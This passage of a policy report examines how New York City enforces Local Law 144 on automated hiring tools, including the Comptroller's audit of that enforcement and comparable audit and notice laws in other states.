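DCWP has relied mainly on complaints, which anyone can submit online or by calling 311, the city's hotline. It accepts reports that an employer used an AEDT without having it audited, publishing a summary of the audit or giving notice. Complainants should include the tool's name and type, according to the city's FAQ, but an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know either. DCWP refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

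Few people have complained. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The most specific figure, two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025, comes from Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news article that attributes it to the Comptroller's audit.

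DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* records 2,494 complaints in 2025, including 525 about protected time off. The tables have no line for Local Law 144, but they may not cover it, so they don't show that nobody complained. A violation of that law is harder to notice than missing sick pay, because a rejected applicant usually cannot see whether software scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

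The fine for a single violation is small, but fines can add up because each day an employer uses a tool in breach of the audit or publication rules is a separate violation. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day. Each later violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500.

Wright and colleagues give a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year, which is 365 times $1,500. Under the statute's wording, a year of daily use without an audit would cost at most $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364, or $546,500. An employer could owe more than this, because each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. Screening 1,000 city residents without notice could add up to about $1.5 million.

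The first fine might be far lower in practice. In 2022, DCWP proposed a schedule of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for any after that. A violation would generally have counted as a second one only if, in the previous two years, the employer had admitted violating the same provision, or had settled or lost a case over it.

Large maximum fines deter employers only if employers expect DCWP to impose them. Ottaway (2024) reported in *'Everyone Ignores' New York City's Workplace AI Law* that management-side specialists were calling the law a "toothless flop" by March 2024.

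### What DCWP can do without a complaint

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely attempts it. The most detailed account of the auditors' findings is Timko and Schmidt's blog post, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

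The statute supports the auditors' view that DCWP can act without waiting for a complaint, since nothing in its sections on penalties and enforcement requires one. The city can seek fines before an administrative tribunal, and its lawyers can ask a court to order an employer to comply. DCWP has also looked for violations without complaints by choosing employers to review from published lists.

Wright and colleagues have a point about investigation, because the same sections provide no right to inspect a tool or demand an employer's records. DCWP has to find that authority elsewhere. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) states that DCWP has investigative authority and that its commissioner can issue subpoenas. That statement appears in a discussion of the city's consumer protection law, so it doesn't settle how far a subpoena could reach under Local Law 144. If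 DCWP can use a subpoena under Local Law 144, it could ask an employer how it weighs a tool's score, which outside researchers cannot find out.

### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers.

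They tested the hotline by calling in complaints about AEDTs, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Staff often sent callers to other agencies, told one to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, and did not record most of the calls as AEDT complaints. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Timko and Schmidt write that "many" complaints were unresolved or poorly reviewed, which is hard to reconcile with a total of two unless they are counting the test calls.

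DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation, and nobody has established that every one was an actual violation.

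The 32 companies came from lists of employers that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union already knew had published audits, so neither review could catch an employer that had published nothing. Failing to publish is the more basic violation, and null compliance makes it hard to detect.

According to DLA Piper, DCWP's reviewers did not follow the agency's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about possible violations. Mayuga had told the Council that DCWP worked with that office when writing the rules, so the agency knew where to find technical help. DCWP also did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their yearly audits, or follow up on leads from federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints.

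DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The explanation about resources is somewhat persuasive. Mayuga testified that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap when the law passed, and she described its approach as "education-first". The claim about non-compliance is much less convincing, because an agency that misses most complaints and reviews only employers that have already published would not see widespread non-compliance if it existed.

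The agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer filing instructions, staff training and better tracking of complaints. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor the yearly audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

Timko and Schmidt list three things DCWP declined to do: study why it receives so few complaints, create a process for finding violations without them, and fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. One of these is probably the recommendation that DCWP partly accepted, since it said it might look into selected cases. The refusals matter more than the promises because better handling of complaints will not reveal many hidden violations if applicants cannot tell that there is anything to complain about.

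Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. Some of the audits that the Comptroller's staff criticized may have been DCI's, because it produced many of the published ones. Timko and Schmidt's figures for the 32 companies and the 17 potential violations match DLA Piper's.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP changed direction in January 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency's first cases under Levine concerned pay and fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). DCWP sued a food delivery platform and its chief executive over alleged wage theft, and reached a settlement of more than $5 million with other delivery platforms. It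 also won a judgment, including over $2.2 million in civil penalties, against an employment agency for charging job seekers illegal placement fees. The law firm's April review does not mention Local Law 144.

In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with an online portal for complaints. Under New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), the office would review complaints and recommend enforcement actions. Hoodline reported that the office could not impose fines itself. The bill was still in committee in June. A portal would help with the misrouted calls, but it would not help applicants who don't know that a tool has scored them.

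In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. According to WilmerHale, DCWP had a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division by November. The firm listed algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advised companies to inventory their AEDTs. DCWP's added resources weaken the argument that it lacks the means to look for violations.

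No penalty under Local Law 144 has been publicly reported yet, though DCWP could have imposed or settled one without publicity. The Comptroller's auditors described enforcement actions under the law as rare.

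## Writing a similar law: what other legislatures kept and changed

No state appears to have adopted New York City's bias audit requirement. Legislators in New Jersey and New York State have introduced bills that would require an audit, and some of the bills reuse the city's wording. Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and California have passed laws on workplace AI that rely on notice, human review or ordinary discrimination law instead.

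The evidence that these measures drew on New York City's law is stronger for some than for others. New Jersey's bills plainly borrow from DCWP's rules, since whole definitions match. Lawyers have described two New York State bills as fixes for the city's law, and Connecticut's act as derived from laws like it. Illinois, Colorado and California legislated later, but no clear evidence ties their laws to New York City's.

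The table sets the city's choices beside two audit bills and the Illinois law.

| | New York City | New Jersey audit bill | New York State BOSS Act (bill) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Output is the only factor, the heaviest one, or overrules the others | Any that influence an employment decision | Any that assist or replace a human decision | Any AI used in covered employment decisions |
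| Who is bound | Employers and employment agencies | Also developers and sellers | Mainly employers | Employers |
| Audit | Yearly, for race and sex | Yearly, for 12 categories | Yearly, for all protected classes | None |
| After a bad result | No required action | Developer carries out the auditor's recommendations | Employer stops using the tool until it responds | A discriminatory effect is itself a violation |
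| Enforcement | City agency | State labor department | State labor department and private lawsuits | State human rights department |

### New Jersey: the city's audit, extended to vendors

New Jersey's most detailed bill is the *Assembly Committee Substitute for Assembly, Nos. 3854 and 4030* (2024). It disqualifies the same auditors as DCWP's rules, in nearly the same words. It also defines the scoring rate by the sample's median and requires ten business days' notice.

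The biggest change is that the rules would bind developers and sellers as well as employers. Nobody could sell, develop or use a tool in the state unless an auditor had tested it within the past year. The sale price would have to include a yearly audit, and the developer would have to carry out the auditor's recommendations and announce in a press release how it had done so. This would help with a problem in New York City, where employers need audits of software whose data the vendor may refuse to share. But the vendor would arrange the audit and then have to do whatever work the auditor recommended, which would give it a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

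The bill adds age, disability, religion and several other categories to race and sex. It does not explain how auditors would get data on them.

Its impact ratio is also less clear than the city's. For a yes-or-no decision, the auditor compares the favorable rate of a protected class with that of a "control class", which the bill never defines. For other decisions, the formula is:

- (protected class's average outcome − control class's average outcome) ÷ standard deviation of all outcomes

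If women average 65 on a test, men average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the result is −0.5. The bill calls both measures an "impact ratio", but when two groups have equal results, the yes-or-no measure is 1 and this one is 0. The second formula also compares averages, an approach that DCWP tried in its first draft and dropped.

The bill's notice rules are better. Within 30 days of using a tool, an employer would have to tell the candidate the names of the tool and its vendor, and give anyone it rejected specific reasons in writing. Employers would also have to keep audit summaries online for ten years after last using the tool, instead of six months.

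Employers would pay up to $500 per violation. A developer's maximum penalty starts at $1,500 and rises by 2 percent for each further day, but the bill doesn't specify whether the increases compound. For one tool sold unlawfully for a year, the maximum would total about $2.5 million without compounding and $103 million with it.

None of this has become law. A companion bill on audit standards died on 12 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A3855* (2024). BillTrack50's *NJ A2726* (2026) and *NJ A1021* (2026) show that both proposals were reintroduced the next day and referred to an Assembly committee, but neither had advanced by February.

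A1021 would have auditors use a tool's training data, whereas DCWP's rules call for historical data from real use. This change would weaken the audit considerably, because training data are the records the software learned from, and the people in them may differ from those who now apply.

### New York State: closing the city's loophole

The clearest case of the city's law serving as a warning comes from *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* (2024) by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers. It describes two state bills, S7623 and A9315, that would have required yearly audits whenever AI helped a person make an employment decision. An employer could no longer have avoided an audit by giving a manager the predominant role. The bills would also have let applicants sue both the employer and the companies that developed and sold the tool. The firm's description of the bills as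 closing a loophole doesn't establish what the sponsors intended.

New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez's bill, the *Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act* (2026), or BOSS Act, keeps much of the city's definition of a covered tool, including the exemptions for calculators and junk email filters. But it drops the word "substantially", so a tool only has to "assist or replace" human decision-making to be covered.

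The required assessment is much broader than the city's. An independent auditor would have to examine:

- whether the traits the tool measures are a scientifically valid way to judge ability to do the job, and whether any could stand in for a protected class;
- disparities in the training data and in the tool's outputs;
- barriers for people with disabilities;
- where there is a disparate impact, whether the tool is the least discriminatory way to assess candidates.

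This would answer Stoyanovich's complaint that the city's audit ignores whether a tool works. The auditor must have gone five years without ties to the tool or to companies that use or offer it, while the city bans employment and financial ties only during the audit. Each assessment, or a summary of it, would go into a public registry within 60 days.

If the auditor found a disparate impact, the employer would have to stop using the tool until it had taken reasonable steps to fix the problem and explained them in writing. An employer that disputed the finding would have to explain why the tool was the least discriminatory option. Candidates could sue for damages of $500 per violation, or more if they had suffered a loss.

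The BOSS Act also changes the role of human review. In New York City, an employer can take its tool outside the law by giving a person's judgment more weight. The state bill would require the employer to do this, using a reviewer who has the expertise and time to check the output and the authority to dispute it or recommend rejecting it. The bill would still require an audit.

One clause seems badly drafted. It bans tools that predict a candidate's "behavior, beliefs, intentions, personality, emotional state, or other characteristic". A tool that predicts job performance is predicting behavior, so the ban, if read literally, could cover most of the tools the bill elsewhere requires employers to audit.

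Gonzalez introduced the bill on 11 May 2026, and it was headed for the Senate's labor committee. A broader bill requiring independent audits of high-risk AI has advanced further through the legislature. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169* (2025) shows that it passed the Senate in June 2025, died in the Assembly, and reached the Senate's finance committee in May 2026.

### What the city is doing next

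New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of the effects of algorithmic tools and AEDTs on "employees and the administration of their municipal duties", which means the city's own workforce, not private employers. The city's technology department must examine how the tools affect hiring and daily work, and consider feedback from employees. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

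No pending Council bill appears to change Local Law 144's coverage test or its audit. Won's proposal for an oversight office would mainly affect complaints and enforcement.

### States that chose duties without audits

Under amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026, an employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, or if it fails to notify employees that it uses AI for covered purposes. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a brief written by employment lawyers, notes that as of June the state had postponed its detailed notice rules. Employers therefore had to give notice before the state had settled when or how they should do so.

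Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made companies assess high-risk systems and work to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before the act took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The new law focuses on notice, records and human review, and it covers job applicants.

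Colorado's new law covers a tool if it "materially influences" an important decision. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027, provided the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

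In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill regulating software used in hiring, promotion and dismissal, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even innocuous tools, HR Dive reported. The version he signed on 30 September 2026, SB 947, covers only discipline and dismissal. An employer that relies primarily on software for those decisions must have a person corroborate them, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Job applicants still have the state's general discrimination law, which regulators say applies fully to automated hiring, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

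Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to give notice, including the tool's trade name, but not to commission an audit. Washington Legal Foundation describes its framework as derived from laws such as Local Law 144. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to explain adverse decisions. Courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily. An employer with bad results could keep them private unless a plaintiff obtained them in a lawsuit.

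### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Local Law 144 leaves the consequences of a low impact ratio to discrimination law. When the Council passed the law, an applicant who saw a ratio of 0.6 could take it to the EEOC, whose guidelines treated a ratio that low as evidence of disparate impact.

The federal government has since turned against these claims. Hall's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give them low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. According to the opinion, an employer can defend a hiring practice by showing that it is reasonable or useful for a valid business purpose. The person suing must show that the specific practice caused the unequal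 results and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them.

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, or end private lawsuits. Judges could still find its reasoning persuasive.

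Applicants in New York can also bring a disparate impact claim under state law. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that makes this claim explicit in the state's Human Rights Law, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law* (2025). Once an applicant shows a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. State courts had already accepted such claims, according to Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026), so the amendment mainly prevents the courts from reversing that position.

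A published audit helps with only part of such a case. It can show a gap between groups in the tool's own selections, which is useful evidence of what caused the unequal outcome, but an audit that pools several employers' data may reveal little about the employer being sued. The city's audit also gives no evidence on whether the tool is related to the job or whether a fairer one exists, both of which the BOSS Act's assessment would cover.

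Applicants can sue under state law if an employer leaves a tool with a low ratio unchanged, but the federal opinion suggests that adjusting the tool because of the racial gap could also be unlawful. National Law Review notes that the 2025 order directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. A legislature that copies the BOSS Act's duty to fix a biased tool should expect that argument in court.

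### Audit mandates or general duties

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues for a general duty. She argues that disparate-impact law already holds any screening device to the right standard, which is that it must measure what the job requires. In 2021 the EEOC used that law to win relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected over a test it could not show was job-related. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. Such a duty applies no matter how much weight the employer gives a tool, and it doesn't depend on a definition of AI.

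But those women knew they had taken a test. An applicant whose résumé gets a low score may not know that software was involved, and has no figures for other applicants. Burrows acknowledges that disparate-impact law doesn't fully address badly designed AI. An audit mandate can supply those figures, though the quality of the city's published audits shows that it often won't.

New Jersey's audit bills are still pending, but its December 2025 rules on disparate impact already impose a general duty on employers. The rules cover any system meant to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making" in employment (New Jersey Administrative Code, *Disparate Impact Discrimination*, 2025). Employers are responsible for tools they buy from vendors, according to Boudjalis's *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (2026). The state says the rules create no additional liability, which probably made them easier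 to adopt than a new audit requirement.

Employers object to the cost of new rules even when the rules don't require an audit. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties, though the bill mainly requires a person to check certain decisions. In Colorado, critics also complained of the first law's broad scope and uncertainty, according to Byte Back (2026).

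The objection about conflicting rules is stronger. The employer in the earlier example gives a résumé score 25 percent of the weight, the same as each of three other criteria. New York City's law doesn't cover that use. Illinois's does, and Colorado's and Connecticut's probably will, because the score can change who gets an interview. If New Jersey and New York State passed their bills, the employer would also need audits there, and New Jersey's ratios would be calculated differently from the city's.

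States could remove much of this burden by agreeing on one coverage test and one set of calculations, even if their penalties differed. A state that already has a strong disparate-impact law would gain most by requiring results for each job with enough applicants and a notice that names the tool, because a rejected applicant could use both in court.
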